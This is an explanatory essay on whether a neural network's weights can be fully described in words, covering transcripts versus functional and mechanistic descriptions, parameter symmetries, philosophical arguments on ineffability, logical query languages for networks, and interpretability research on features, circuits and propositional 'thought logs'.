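# Can the weights of a neural network be described in language, and what would a description leave out?

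## What a weights file contains and what it would mean to describe it

A neural network is a computer program whose behaviour depends mostly on a long list of numbers, called its weights. Chatbots, image classifiers and translation systems are neural networks. The larger language models have hundreds of billions of weights. An automatic procedure called training adjusts the weights until the network does well on many examples, and the developers then save them in a file.

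That file determines what the network does, but a person who opens it sees only decimals. A hospital that relies on a network would like to know how it will behave in cases nobody has tried, and a scientist may want to learn what it has picked up from the data. Both would prefer a description in sentences. People disagree about how much of a weights file sentences can convey, partly because they dispute the facts and partly because they use the word "describe" for quite different things.

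### Weights, architecture and activations

A neural network is built from units, or artificial neurons. A unit multiplies each number it receives by a weight, adds up the products, and adds another number, the bias. Training sets the biases too, and people usually count them among the weights. In the perceptron, an early kind of unit from the 1950s and 1960s, the output is all or nothing, and the unit fires only if the total is above zero.

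A frost alarm needs only one perceptron. It takes the temperature T in degrees Celsius and fires when w × T + b is above zero, with w = −1 and b = 3. The total is −1 + 3 = 2 at 1 degree, so the alarm fires, and −10 + 3 = −7 at 10 degrees, so it does not fire.

The totals 2 and −7 are activations, the internal numbers a network computes while processing a particular input. Unlike the weights, they change from one input to the next. Much of the recent work on describing networks in words deals with activations. One example is the natural language autoencoder, a pair of language models in which one turns an activation into text and the other rebuilds the activation from that text.

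*Using neural nets to recognize handwritten digits*, a chapter of the beginners' textbook Neural Networks and Deep Learning, shows that a perceptron with two weights of −2 and a bias of 3 computes NAND, the logical operation that is false only when both inputs are true. Circuits of NAND gates can carry out any computation, so networks of perceptrons can too. Practical networks arrange their units in layers, each feeding the next, and the layers between input and output are called hidden layers.

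The architecture specifies how a network is wired, including how many layers it has, how many units are in each layer, and what rule a unit applies to its total input. A network with 600 inputs, two hidden layers of 32 units and six outputs has 20,486 weights, and someone with only the list of weights could not tell which number multiplies which input. Atkinson (2024) points out in *Exploring Automated Weight Space Interpretability* that the weights and architecture together fully specify what a network does on every possible input.

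### Training, fine-tuning and adapters

Training usually starts from random weights. It runs the network on an example, such as an image of a handwritten 9, and compares the output with the right answer. It then works out for each weight whether a slightly higher or lower value would have reduced the error, moves every weight a small step in that direction, and repeats this with more examples. This works badly with perceptrons, because a tiny change in one weight can flip a perceptron's output from 0 to 1 and disrupt the network's answers on other images. Practical networks therefore use units whose output changes gradually.

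The program in Neural Networks and Deep Learning that learns to read digits in this way is 74 lines long and gets more than 96 percent of them right. The chapter explains that nobody writes the rules by hand because attempts to make a rule like "a 9 has a loop at the top" precise run into one exception after another. Whatever the network has learned about how a 9 looks is in its weights, not in the 74 lines a person wrote.

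Fine-tuning is further training of a network that already works. NTIA's *Background*, a US government account of the technology, gives the example of users who fine-tune a model on text from a language or culture that the original data lacked. An adapter achieves something similar by adding a small set of new weights beside the original ones, which stay unchanged. A square table of weights with 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns holds about 16.8 million numbers. A common type of adapter changes the table's effect by adding the product of two thin tables, which together hold 65,536 numbers if they are eight numbers wide. Describing an adapter is a narrower job than describing a whole network, because the description only has to cover what has changed.

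### Four things that "describing the weights" can mean

| Kind of description | Question it answers | For the frost alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Transcript | Which numbers are in the file? | "−1, 3" |
| Function | Which output follows from which input? | "Fires below 3 degrees" |
| Mechanism | How does the network get from input to output? | "Compares the negated temperature with a threshold" |
| Summary | What has the network learned to do? | "A frost warning" |

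A transcript of the weights is exact only when combined with the architecture. If the unit fired when its total was below zero instead of above it, the same "−1, 3" would be an alarm for temperatures above 3 degrees.

The statement of the function covers infinitely many temperatures in four words because the alarm follows a simple rule. A description of a network that treated every temperature as a special case would need an entry for each. The statement doesn't specify how the alarm works inside. Suppose another alarm has two hidden perceptrons, one that fires below 3 degrees and one that fires below 1 degree, and an output unit that goes off if either fires. It behaves like the original at every temperature. But if someone cuts the connection from the first hidden unit, this alarm still works below 1 degree, whereas cutting the only connection in the original one-unit alarm stops it responding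 to temperature at all. The repairman could have predicted this difference from a description of the mechanism.

Unlike the other three descriptions, "a frost warning" includes something that is not in the file, namely that the input is a temperature. It also leaves out the number 3, which is in the file. If the input were instead the number of boxes left in a storeroom, the same unit would be a reorder warning that goes off when fewer than three remain. The model cards that developers publish with their networks come closest to this kind of description. According to NTIA, they usually contain a model's technical details, intended uses and test results.

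All four descriptions exist for at least one real network, though a small one. GPT-6 Astra, a large language model from OpenAI, wrote the network's 20,486 weights so that it could play a miniature version of Breakout, the arcade game in which a paddle keeps a ball in the air to knock out bricks. *Replicating and Extending Weight-Space Programming* (Goworek, Hickey and colleagues, 2026), from the Alan Turing Institute, examines this network. The transcript is 20,486 numbers, of which 815 are not zero. To describe the function, two language models each wrote a program that chooses the same move as the network in all 49,189 game states tested. They were given the weights, the architecture and the rules of the game, but were not allowed to run the network. The mechanism is that two of the six first-layer units in use detect the ball's direction, the other four compute where it will come down,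 and the second layer moves the paddle there. The summary is "plays Breakout", which would lead most people to assume that the network takes account of the bricks, although it has no connection to them.

Astra composed these weights according to a plan, whereas a network that learns the game by ordinary training has hardly any zeros among its weights and may be harder to describe. Astra's network also matches its program even on boards that could never occur in a game. Goworek and colleagues examined another Breakout network, by Anthropic's model Claude Opus 5.5, that could be translated exactly into rules only for boards that can occur. A statement of a network's function therefore needs to specify whether it covers all inputs, the inputs that can arise, or only the ones somebody has tried.

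### Different numbers, same behaviour

Doubling the alarm's weight and bias gives w = −2 and b = 6. The total is now 4 at 1 degree, 0 at 3 degrees and −14 at 10 degrees. Each total is twice the old one, so it is above zero in the same cases, and the alarm still fires exactly when the temperature is below 3 degrees. The same holds for any positive multiplier, so the alarm's behaviour depends only on the signs and ratio of the two numbers in its file. Corrales, Miller and Morgenshtern prove the general case in *Solutions to problem set 5*, written for a university course. They show that multiplying all the weights and biases of a perceptron network by the same positive constant does not change its behaviour.

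Most modern units output an amount instead of a yes or no, so rescaling their incoming weights and bias requires a matching correction. A ReLU unit, a very common type, outputs its total when that is positive and zero otherwise. Doubling the weights and bias that lead into the unit doubles its output, and halving the weights that lead out of it cancels the effect.

The order of the units in a hidden layer does not matter either. Swapping two units, together with the weights leading into and out of each, leaves the next layer's inputs unchanged. A layer of 32 units has 32! orderings, about 2.6 × 10^35, which all compute the same function. Each ordering gives a different file as long as no two units are alike. With two such layers, as in the Breakout network, there are about 7 × 10^70 equivalent files. The choice of ordering still accounts for little of the file's size, because specifying one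 ordering of 32 units takes about 118 bits, less than four weights occupy at 32 bits each.

Deng, Shen and Xiong (2026) prove in *Sharp Covering-Number Bounds for Feedforward ReLU Networks via Parameter Symmetries* that any sufficiently smooth rule for changing the weights that applies to every ReLU network of a given shape and never changes the function is a combination of rescaling and reordering. Rescaling lets one number per hidden unit be chosen freely, so a ReLU network with the layout of the Breakout player would have 64 free numbers out of 20,486, or 0.3 percent.

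The theorem is about recipes that work for all settings of the weights. A particular setting can have additional equivalents that compute the same function, as with the alarm that has a superfluous second unit. The survey *Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces* (Zhao, Walters and Yu, 2025) gives a simpler example. A ReLU unit with weight 0 and bias 0 always outputs zero, and so does one with weight 0 and bias −1, yet no rescaling turns one into the other. For networks of tanh units, an older type with a smooth S-shaped response, the function determines the weights under known conditions, up to reordering and flips of sign.

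Transformers, the architecture behind today's language models, allow more changes to their weights that leave the output the same than the small networks above do. Their attention heads, the parts that relate one word of the input to another, contain two tables of weights that affect the result only through their product. Zhao and colleagues show that one can multiply the first table by any invertible matrix and undo the change in the second. For a head with an inner width of 64, that leaves 64 × 64 = 4,096 numbers free to vary.

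Some of this surplus matters when the weights change. Add 1 to the bias of each version of the frost alarm. The pair (−1, 3) becomes (−1, 4), which fires below 4 degrees, and (−2, 6) becomes (−2, 7), which fires below 3.5. The same change moves the first alarm's threshold twice as far as the second's. Large networks behave similarly. Deng and colleagues cite earlier work in which rescaling the weights leaves the function unchanged but makes the error rise far more steeply around the trained weights. Two files with identical behaviour can therefore respond differently to the same step of fine-tuning, and a description of the function alone would leave out this difference.

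The surplus can also mislead whoever reads the weights. Atkinson trained a network to guess, from the weights of 60,000 small image classifiers, which of 1,000 kinds of object each could recognise. At first the right answer was among its ten best guesses 47 percent of the time. Atkinson then added reordered copies of the same classifiers to the training set, up to 400 for each original, and the figure rose to 86 percent. The copies behaved the same as the originals, so training on them taught the network to disregard the ordering.

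### The remainder and the round-trip test

The remainder is whatever the weights or activations contain that a given reader cannot recover from a given description. A round-trip test measures it. Someone turns the numbers into text, a reader who has never seen the numbers rebuilds them or the network's behaviour from the text alone, and the tester compares the result with the original.

A reader who knows the architecture can recover the weights exactly from the transcript "−1, 3". From "fires below 3 degrees", the reader may produce (−1, 3), (−2, 6) or (−10, 30), which all give the same behaviour but differ in scale. "Compares the negated temperature with a threshold" reveals more about the inside of the alarm, but it is less useful for recovering the weights because it omits the threshold's value.

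How much the description "a frost warning" leaves out depends on the reader and on the temperatures tested. A reader who thinks of frost as water freezing will build an alarm that fires below 0. On whole degrees from −5 to 10, it disagrees with the original at 0, 1 and 2, which is three readings out of sixteen. It agrees with the original on every night colder than −5, so a test on only those nights would show no loss. A gardener knows that frost can form on the ground while the air above is still a few degrees warmer, so he may well build an alarm that fires below 3, which would match the original on any test.

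A good score can therefore reflect what the reader already knew, so a careful tester also checks what the same reader produces with no description or a scrambled one. Similar checks are needed when the reader works from the weights themselves. When Goworek and colleagues showed Astra and Opus 5.5 the weights of four game-playing networks, both named the game correctly every time, but they dropped to chance when the weights were shuffled. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a model whose weights are public, answered "Pac-Man" for seven of eight shuffled networks, typically with 80 percent confidence, so its answers on the intact networks are weak evidence that it read the weights.

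A machine can do the rebuilding instead of a person. *Program-as-Weights* (Zhang, Hotsko and colleagues, 2026), for instance, presents a system that compiles a plain-language specification into a small neural program. Once machines count as readers, the size of the remainder can vary widely for the same description. A transcript of a network's billion weights leaves no remainder for a computer that has the architecture, but leaves out nearly everything for a person who has an afternoon to spend on the same printout.

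### Four views and what divides them

On one view, a complete description of every network already exists, because a weights file is a text in a small alphabet of digits that anyone can print. Others want more than a printout and think words can state everything that matters about a network. For them, "fires below 3 degrees" is the model of a good description, and larger networks need longer descriptions of the same kind. A third group thinks the frost alarm is a misleading example, because training leaves behind a vast number of small, irregular adjustments, and a text that described them adequately would be about as long as the file. A fourth group thinks the obstacle is vocabulary. People had the word "frost" before anyone built the alarm, but a network may sort its inputs by properties that no language has a word for, or have know-how that no set of statements conveys.

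Much of the disagreement is about who must be able to use the description. A printout of the weights is hard to improve on if the reader can be a machine, but length and vocabulary become obstacles if the reader has to be a person. People also disagree about what must be preserved when the network is rebuilt from its description. Preserving its behaviour on every input, or its mechanism as well, is much more demanding than preserving its behaviour on everyday inputs. Researchers can measure how short a description can get before the rebuilt network's behaviour gets worse. It is less clear whether missing words are a permanent limit, because people coin new words and learn from examples and practice what they could not have learned from a definition.

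## The view that a weights file is already a full description

People who think that a network needs no further description start from how computers store numbers. A computer gives each weight a fixed number of bits, commonly 16 or 32, so a 16-bit weight can take at most 65,536 different values. The argument then goes like this:

1. A weights file contains finitely many weights with finitely many bits each, so the whole file is a finite string of zeros and ones.
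2. Anyone with enough time can write down a finite string or read it aloud, in bits or in ordinary decimals.
3. Together with the architecture, the string settles what the network outputs for every input.
4. A text that people can write therefore fixes everything the network does.

The third step holds only if the statement of the architecture specifies how the arithmetic is done as well as how the units are connected. Computers round their results as they add, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different total. A complete text must therefore include the order of the additions and the rounding rule. This adds little length, because the program that runs a network is usually far shorter than the weights file.

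The weights take up most of the text. A person reading one number aloud each second would finish the 20,486 weights of the Breakout network in five hours and 41 minutes. A language model with 8 billion weights, which is small by current standards, would take one person about 250 years without a break, or 760 people a year at eight hours a day.

In *Ineffability and Philosophy*, the philosopher André Kukla (2005) calls a fact unexecutable if a speaker has a suitable sentence for it but cannot say that sentence, and unrepresentable if the language has no sentence for it. The argument requires only that the 8 billion weights be representable, which they are, even though they are unexecutable for any one person.

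### Whether there are enough sentences

One objection is that there are more numbers than sentences. Hofweber (2006) discusses it in *Inexpressible Properties and Propositions* while defending a theory that ties properties closely to the phrases that express them. A language has a finite vocabulary and its phrases have finite length, so one could list them all, shortest first and alphabetically within each length. No such list can hold all the real numbers, which include every endless decimal. Given any list of them, one can construct a decimal out of 4s and 5s whose first digit differs from the first digit of the first number, whose second digit differs from the second digit of the second number, and so on. The list does not contain this decimal. For each real number there is a different property of being larger than that number, so there are more properties than phrases.

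A weights file stores each weight in a finite number of bits, so it cannot contain an arbitrary real number. The frost alarm's two 16-bit numbers allow at most about 4.3 billion different files, and each has a transcript. For 8 billion 16-bit weights, the number of possible files is 2 to the power of 128 billion, which is still finite. If the alarm's threshold could be any real number, there would be more possible alarms than sentences, and most of them would have no description of their own. The objection would therefore regain some force for an analogue circuit in which the exact value of a voltage served as a weight.

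Hofweber's own reply relies on context rather than rounding. Ancient Greek had no phrase for "tasting better than Diet Pepsi", but a speaker with a can in front of him could have said "tasting better than this". In the same way, "larger than this" expresses the right property for any real number that the context supplies. This may be enough for a theory of properties, but it would fail a round-trip test, because someone who reads "larger than this" in a letter cannot recover the number. The reply from finite storage is stronger for weights, because the reader needs only the text and the architecture.

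The philosopher Nelson Goodman explained in *Languages of Art* (1968) why only some things can be copied exactly. In a notational system, such as a musical score, each mark belongs to one of a set of separate characters, and a reader can tell which. In a dense system, there is always another character between any two, so no inspection can settle exactly which one a mark belongs to. A thermometer without a scale is dense if every height of the mercury counts as a different reading. A weights file is notational because each bit is read as either 0 or 1, even if the mark recording it is imperfect, so even a copy of a copy can be exact.

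Goodman also required that it be possible to work back from a performance to the score. A weights file meets this condition if the "performance" is the list of numbers it encodes, but not if the performance is the network's behaviour, because "−1, 3" and "−2, 6" produce the same frost alarm.

### Which speaker and which language

A claim that something cannot be put into words is incomplete unless it specifies whose words. Kukla calls a fact weakly ineffable if a particular language has no sentence for it, and humanly ineffable if no language that humans could use has one. At the next grade, no speaker that the laws of nature allow could express the fact, and at the highest, no logically possible language could. Sharfstein (2006), in a review of *Ineffability and Philosophy*, quotes Kukla's conclusion that it is rational to believe in weak human ineffabilities, while the grades above them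 remain speculative.

English already has the digits to express the transcript of a weights file, so the transcript is not an example of any of these grades of inexpressibility. Kukla also warns against mistaking length for inexpressibility. When bilingual speakers cannot find an English version of a foreign sentence, the reason may be that the shortest version is too long for them to process.

Hofweber distinguishes between what a language can express by itself, what its speakers can express in their actual situations, and what they could express if any object at all were available to point to. A technician with a disk in her hand can say "the network on this disk", which picks out all 8 billion weights in five words, but a listener who has no access to the disk learns almost nothing about them.

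People can also add words to a language. Pruss (2025), in a blog post, calls such an extension weak if existing words are enough to introduce the new one, as when mathematicians define "continuous" using "limit". A strong extension requires something outside language, such as pointing at a sample. Naming a stored network requires only a weak extension, since someone could call it "Xyzzy" and give the transcript as the definition. Every network can therefore have a one-word description, although a reader who lacks the definition learns nothing from it.

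Kukla discusses an argument of Nietzsche's about the limits of description. No two leaves are quite alike, so the word "leaf" omits whatever makes each one unique, and if a leaf has infinitely many properties, no finite stock of concepts can cover them all. Kukla answers that nobody has shown the number to be infinite, and that a million concepts, or 10^100, might be enough. A weights file contains a finite number of values, which anyone can count, so the argument does not apply to them.

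### Copying a string is not saying what it means

Critics of the full-description view object that the readers could spend 250 years reading every weight aloud and still be unable to say what the network does. Similarly, a typist who knows no Hungarian can copy a Hungarian letter without a mistake and not know what it says.

The sociologist Harry Collins makes this complaint more precise in *Tacit and Explicit Knowledge* (2010). He uses "string" for any physical object with a pattern on it, including ink on paper and sound waves in air. Transforming a string means moving its pattern into another medium, which a machine can do. Translating between languages, however, requires someone to interpret the original.

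Collins distinguishes four things people may mean by calling something explicable: a longer string succeeds where a shorter one failed, a string works better in another physical form, a machine can do what a person does, or scientists can explain how the thing works. A weights file already meets the third condition, because a computer can load it and do the task. People who ask for a description usually want the fourth, a scientific explanation.

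*Tacit Knowledge and Its Antonyms* criticises Collins for treating strings, instead of words or signs, as the mark of what is explicit, and so blurring the difference between knowledge and the things that knowledge can be about. For example, an expert can work out from a tree's rings which years were dry, but nobody would call the rings a statement about rainfall. A weights file could likewise be full of evidence about what a network has learned without stating any of it.

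Part of this objection is easy to answer. The bare list "−1, 3" isn't a statement, but adding labels turns it into a true sentence: "The weight from the thermometer to the alarm unit is −1, and the unit's bias is 3." We still need to get from such sentences to interesting ones, and logicians have worked out a way to do this.

### Defining a network's properties in logic

In *Query Languages for Machine-Learning Models*, Grohe (2026) treats a network as a weighted structure, which is a finite set of things, here the units, with numbers attached. One function assigns a weight to each connected pair of units, and another assigns a bias to each unit that is not an input. The frost alarm has two units, one weight and one bias.

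Grohe's basic query language, FO(SUM), can refer to these units and numbers. It combines logical terms such as "and", "not" and "for every unit" with arithmetic and sums over sets of units. This is enough to define the value each unit of a ReLU network computes from a given input.

One property that Grohe defines is that of being a useless connection for a given input. In slightly simplified notation, the definition is:

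useless(a, b) := edge(a, b) ∧ ∀x (output(x) → value(x) = value′(x, a, b))

The symbol ∧ means "and", ∀x means "for every unit x", and the arrow means "if … then". The term value′ is the value of x calculated without the connection from a to b. In English, a connection from a to b is useless if it exists and every output unit has the same value with it as without it.

The definition also makes sense for perceptrons, including the alarm with two hidden units, one firing below 3 degrees and the other below 1. At 2 degrees only the first hidden unit fires, so its connection to the output is not useless. At 0 degrees both fire, and each connection is useless because the other is enough to set off the alarm. But cutting both would silence the alarm, so an engineer could not delete every connection that satisfies the formula.

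Other properties concern every possible input at once. Grohe calls an input irrelevant if changing it alone never moves the output by more than a chosen tolerance. A hospital might want to know whether a patient's postcode is irrelevant to a network's estimate of her risk. Such properties are hard to state in FO(SUM) because it can refer only to a finite set of units, while the possible inputs are infinitely many real numbers.

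In *Query languages for neural networks* (2024), Grohe and three co-authors solved this problem for ReLU networks of fixed depth with a fixed number of inputs. Such a network divides the possible inputs into finitely many regions, and within each region its output follows a single linear formula. The weights determine where the regions lie, so FO(SUM) can define the regions and check them one by one. It can also express whether a network's average output over inputs from 0 to 1 is zero, which a comparable logic that refers only to the network's inputs and outputs cannot express.

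Without the restriction to a fixed depth, FO(SUM) cannot express any property that depends only on a network's behaviour and that some networks have and others lack. This is because a formula can examine only a neighbourhood of limited size, whereas one can stretch a connection into a long chain of extra units without changing what the network computes. A version of the language with recursion can evaluate networks of any depth. However, *Recursive querying of neural networks via weighted structures* (Grohe, Standke and colleagues, 2026) identifies a property that a computer can check efficiently but that this richer language cannot express. Developers normally know the depth of their own networks, so the fixed-depth restriction matters less in practice than in theory.

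This work answers much of the complaint about copying by showing that precise statements about behaviour and mechanism follow from the weights. But someone still has to think of the question, and no formula about the weights can show that the frost alarm's input is a temperature.

### Why possessing the text does not give its consequences

A small network can have more consequences than anyone could list. Two ReLU units can compute a function on the numbers from 0 to 1 that doubles x when x is below one half and otherwise returns 2 − 2x. A network with 50 such layers needs only 301 weights, which a person could read aloud in five minutes. Its graph is a zigzag of 2^50 straight pieces, about 1.1 quadrillion, and inspecting them at one per second would take some 36 million years.

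Anyone who notices that this network repeats the same fold can reason about it without inspecting the pieces, but networks in general may not have such a shortcut. Grohe and his co-authors proved that it is NP-complete to decide whether a ReLU network ever gives an output other than zero, even if it has only one input and one output. It is easy to check whether a suggested input gives a nonzero output by running the network on it. But nobody knows a method that finds such an input quickly for every network that has one, and most computer scientists believe none exists. Deciding whether the average output over inputs between 0 and 1 differs from zero is at least as hard.

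Inputs stored in finite memory have a limited number of possible values, so in principle a computer could answer a question about a network's behavior by trying them all. It can try all 65,536 values of a single 16-bit input in a moment. With ten such inputs there are about 1.5 × 10^48 combinations, far too many to try.

These results are about the hardest cases. Grohe shows that for any fixed depth and number of inputs, a computer can efficiently answer the question about non-zero outputs. This helps little with large networks, because the number of regions can grow steeply with depth and the number of inputs. Trained networks may be much easier than the worst case, and the two language models that Goworek and colleagues tested derived exact programs from the weights of the small Breakout network. But cryptographers have proved, under standard cryptographic assumptions, that some networks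 have properties that no efficient algorithm can find from the weights.

Rewriting the file in better words would not remove the difficulty. If a procedure could quickly turn every weights file into a description that let a reader quickly tell whether the network's output is ever non-zero, the two together would solve an NP-complete problem quickly. Most computer scientists believe this is impossible. If they are right, then for some networks either writing such a description or using it must take a very long time.

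## The view that words can state everything that matters

People who think words are enough claim that a text of manageable length could answer the questions anyone has reason to ask about a network, though they accept that no text could list every consequence of its weights. A hospital that relies on a network, for example, needs answers to a limited number of questions, such as which symptoms the network responds to and when it is likely to be wrong. This view depends on the hypothesis that the activations inside trained networks are made up of properties that people can name.

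### Features as directions

A feature is a property of the input that a network represents internally. According to the feature hypothesis, networks represent most features as directions in the space of their activations. Suppose a layer has two units, and the direction for the feature "this text is about cooking" is (0.8, 0.6). The feature's strength is the sum of each activation multiplied by the matching number. Activations of 4 and 3 give 3.2 + 1.8 = 5, so the feature is strongly present. Activations of −3 and 4 give −2.4 + 2.4 = 0, so it is absent, even though the second unit is more active than before. The second unit's activation alone therefore doesn't show whether the feature is present.

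A layer with two units has room for only two directions at right angles. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Large Language Model Alignment* (2026) describes a further hypothesis, superposition, that networks store more features than they have units by letting the features' directions overlap. The overlap does little harm if only a few features are present at once. A sparse autoencoder is meant to undo it by rewriting each activation as a sum of a few features from a long learned list.

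In *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, the philosopher David Chalmers (2025) discusses a well-known 2024 study of Anthropic's language model Claude 3 Sonnet. Its largest autoencoder had 34 million features, of which only about 100 were active at a time. One feature responded to texts and pictures of the Golden Gate Bridge, and when the researchers amplified it, the model's answers kept returning to the bridge. Others seemed to stand for Rwanda, neuroscience or sadness. Just under half of the features seemed interpretable, though the interpretations came from Claude itself.

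### When names add up to an explanation

A list of active features alone does not explain what a network does with them. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) points out that such a list describes activations in isolation, while behaviour comes from many components interacting. Researchers therefore look for circuits, which are parts of a network where some features produce others. In the image classifier InceptionV1, for example, features for lines combine into features for curves.

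For named features and the relations among them to explain a network, five things must be true:

1. The named features account for nearly all of the activations that affect the output, so deleting the rest changes little.
2. Each name allows a reader to predict when the feature will be active on new inputs, and how strongly.
3. The description states how each feature depends on earlier ones and how the output depends on the last ones.
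4. When someone alters a feature inside the network, the output changes as the description predicts.
5. The description is short enough, or well enough organised, for a reader to make these predictions from it.

The frost alarm with two hidden perceptrons meets all five conditions if its features are named "below 3 degrees" and "below 1 degree". If the second were named "freezing" instead, a reader would wrongly expect the alarm to stay silent at 0.5 degrees after the first connection is cut.

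The fourth condition distinguishes an explanation from a plausible story. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a textbook on the theory of deep learning, asks researchers to propose internal variables, derive predictions from them and test those predictions by intervening on the network. Chalmers describes an experiment of this kind by Kenneth Li and colleagues, who trained a network on the board game Othello. They then trained probes, small classifiers that read a property off the activations, to tell which squares held black or white pieces. When they changed the activations for one square from "black" to "white", the network's moves became better suited to a board with a white piece there.

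The network's representation had looked more complicated than it was because people had described it in the wrong terms. The colour of a piece did not seem to correspond to a simple direction. *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (2024) recounts that later work found directions were enough if researchers asked instead whether a piece belonged to the player about to move or to the opponent.

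Othello has fixed rules and a board that anyone can check. According to *Can Mechanistic Interpretability Help Explain LLM Agent Failures?* (2026), most successful explanations come from narrow tasks with fixed inputs. These explanations show that names can together explain a particular behaviour, which is much less than explaining a whole language model.

### Beliefs and goals

Chalmers thinks that concepts alone are the wrong unit of description. If the features for "kill" and "humans" are both active, the network could be representing an instruction to kill humans or an instruction not to. The description needs a proposition, something that can be true or false, such as "the Golden Gate Bridge is large". It also needs the network's attitude to the proposition, because believing that a war has started is very different from having a war as a goal.

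He proposes a "thought log", a running record of a system's attitudes. In his chess example, the entries are the goal of winning, the judgement, with probability 0.8, that a certain queen move will win, the goal of making that move, and the move itself. An extended log would also record which attitudes were reasons for which others, and the mechanism behind each.

Chalmers places active judgements in the activations and standing beliefs in the weights. A network that has learned that Paris is the capital of France holds this belief even while processing a recipe. A log of one conversation therefore describes only what the weights did on that occasion, whereas a description of the weights would have to list the network's standing beliefs and goals.

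To decide what an internal state represents, researchers can look at what usually causes it and how it affects later processing. Chalmers expects a good theory to use both, and current methods often fall short. In one experiment he discusses, researchers found the part of a language model that mattered most for completing "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Paris", and edited it. The model's output then placed the tower in Rome and advised visitors to fly there. But when the researchers started with Rome and asked for the name of its tower, the output did not mention the Eiffel Tower. A log entry that read "believes the Eiffel Tower is in Rome" would lead a reader to expect the Eiffel Tower as the answer to that question too.

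One limit Chalmers admits is that a system may have infinitely many standing beliefs, because anyone who believes that Paris is in France arguably also believes that either Paris is in France or the moon is made of cheese. He suggests recording only active or important attitudes, or searching for those that meet a given criterion. Unless the log includes mechanisms, it would still leave out whether a network stores a belief or works it out when asked. The difference matters to an engineer because a network may still be able to derive a belief after the stored version is deleted.

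Some contents do not resemble sentences. Chalmers counts a mouse's map of its surroundings as a generalised propositional attitude because the map can be accurate or inaccurate, and its content could be stated as a spatial structure. He allows new notation for propositions that no existing language can express, though the notation may capture them imperfectly. Perception is harder to log, because the log might have to give its reader the experience of red or else specify the colour only mathematically.

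Content may also depend on the world outside the network. The frost alarm's file, for example, does not show that its input is a temperature. Chalmers would either give the interpreter facts about the network's surroundings or restrict the log to content that depends only on what is inside the network.

Critics doubt that language models have attitudes to record. *Language Without Propositions* (2026), an unreviewed preprint, claims that current models have no internal representation of propositions as things that are true or false. Chalmers responds by requiring less of an attitude. Even a thermostat represents the temperature and has a target, and such states can help predict behaviour whether or not they amount to beliefs. The Othello experiment supports him, because changing what the network represented about a square changed its moves accordingly.

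Gottlieb, Kemp and Trager argue in *How LLMs Might Think* (2026) that if language models think at all, they move from one thought to the next by association, as "salt" may bring "pepper" to mind, never by inference. They consider this compatible with Chalmers's project but think it fits better with descriptions in terms of concepts. If they are right, it would be a mistake to log one state as the reason for another, though it could still be correct to log the first as the cause of the second.

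### New words at a useful level of detail

Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025), researchers at Google DeepMind, think that people need new words to understand AI. *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary* starts from the premise that humans and machines form different concepts, even where the same word seems to fit both. One example is the "sentiment neuron", a unit in an OpenAI network whose activation tracked fairly well whether a text was positive or negative. Hewitt and colleagues would call its concept "sentiment-M", with M for machine, as a reminder that it probably differs from human sentiment in ways nobody has yet worked out.

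A good new word needs a useful level of detail. A word for the exact positions of the chairs around one table would almost never be used again, and "thing" applies to so much that a listener learns very little from it. Hewitt and colleagues place a full account of a network's circuits near the first extreme. They doubt that such an account would scale to large models, and add that a complete map of the nervous system of the worm *C. elegans* has not been enough to understand it. At the other extreme, the statement that the chess program AlphaZero will give up pieces for a better position is true, but too general to let anyone control or trust the program.

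Hewitt and colleagues concede that existing words may be able to describe any concept, although the description could be long and cumbersome. Speakers without the word "house" could describe one each time, but they would find it harder to form "houseboat" or "courthouse". The dispute with people who think present vocabulary is sufficient is therefore about convenience more than about what language can express. A new word defined in existing words would be what Pruss calls a weak extension. Hewitt and colleagues also try a method that is closer to teaching a word by pointing at samples. They add a new word to a language model and use pairs of better and worse answers to adjust only the numbers that represent this word, until it steers the model towards the better kind.

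A new label is less likely to mislead than a familiar one, partly because it conveys less information. Someone told only that a unit represents "sentiment-M" cannot predict when the unit will be active. Hewitt and colleagues recognise that people can refer to a concept without understanding it, and they want new words to stand for concepts that a person could learn with some help. The words therefore need examples or instruction, which count towards the length of the description.

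### Deciding in advance what matters

If "what matters" means whatever people can put into words, the view is true by definition and we learn nothing about networks from it. Some definitions of a feature can lead to this problem. *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025) defines features as any interpretable properties encoded in neurons, which rules out uninterpretable features by definition. By contrast, *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) lists single neurons, directions and parts of circuits among the things researchers call features, and *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (2025) treats "What is a feature?" as an open question.

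In *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024) avoid this defect by defining a feature as any function that assigns one or more numbers to some of the possible inputs. Whether people have a name for a given feature is then an empirical question.

Defenders can also avoid the circle by deciding what the description is for before anyone writes it. The hospital could list which kinds of patients concern it, which of the network's decisions it must predict and how many errors it will tolerate. If readers of the description then predict those decisions well enough, it contains what matters to the hospital. An engineer who plans to fine-tune the same network might need more, because sets of weights that produce identical behaviour can respond differently to further training.

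Hewitt and colleagues propose counting a new word as a success if people can use it to communicate something useful. A machine's word for "good" meets this standard if someone can reliably get good, short answers by using it. But drivers can use an accelerator without knowing how an engine works, so being able to control a machine with a word is weak evidence that the word has conveyed an explanation.

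Once the purpose is fixed in advance, the view can be tested and could turn out to be false. More than half of the features in the largest Claude 3 Sonnet autoencoder had no clear interpretation, but that doesn't show they are noise. Removing them would show whether the decisions in question change.

### Days of the week in a circle

A single direction represents an amount, such as how much a text is about cooking, so it does not suit the days of the week. If a network numbered them from 1 to 7 along a line, Sunday would be as far as possible from Monday, although the two are neighbours. Placing the days on a circle solves this, using two numbers per day. With Monday as day 0, day k is at (cos(2πk/7), sin(2πk/7)).

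Engels and colleagues found such circles for days and months in the language models GPT-2 and Mistral 7B. They wanted to exclude two-number features that are really two simpler features. Latitude and longitude, for example, count as separate features because they can vary independently. They also wanted to exclude features that split into parts that are never active together, such as breeds of dog. On the weekday circle, the coordinates are not independent, since a first coordinate of 1 forces the second to be 0, and rotating the axes does not make them independent.

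Engels and colleagues tested whether models use the circles by giving them problems such as working out which day is two days after Monday. Mistral 7B solved 31 of 49 weekday problems and 125 of 144 month problems. GPT-2, which also has the circles, solved only 8 weekday problems and 10 month problems. In Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B, the researchers changed the part of the activation that lies on the circle to match a different day and set the rest of the activation to its average. In early layers, this shifted the answer almost as much as replacing the layer's entire activation at the word for the day.

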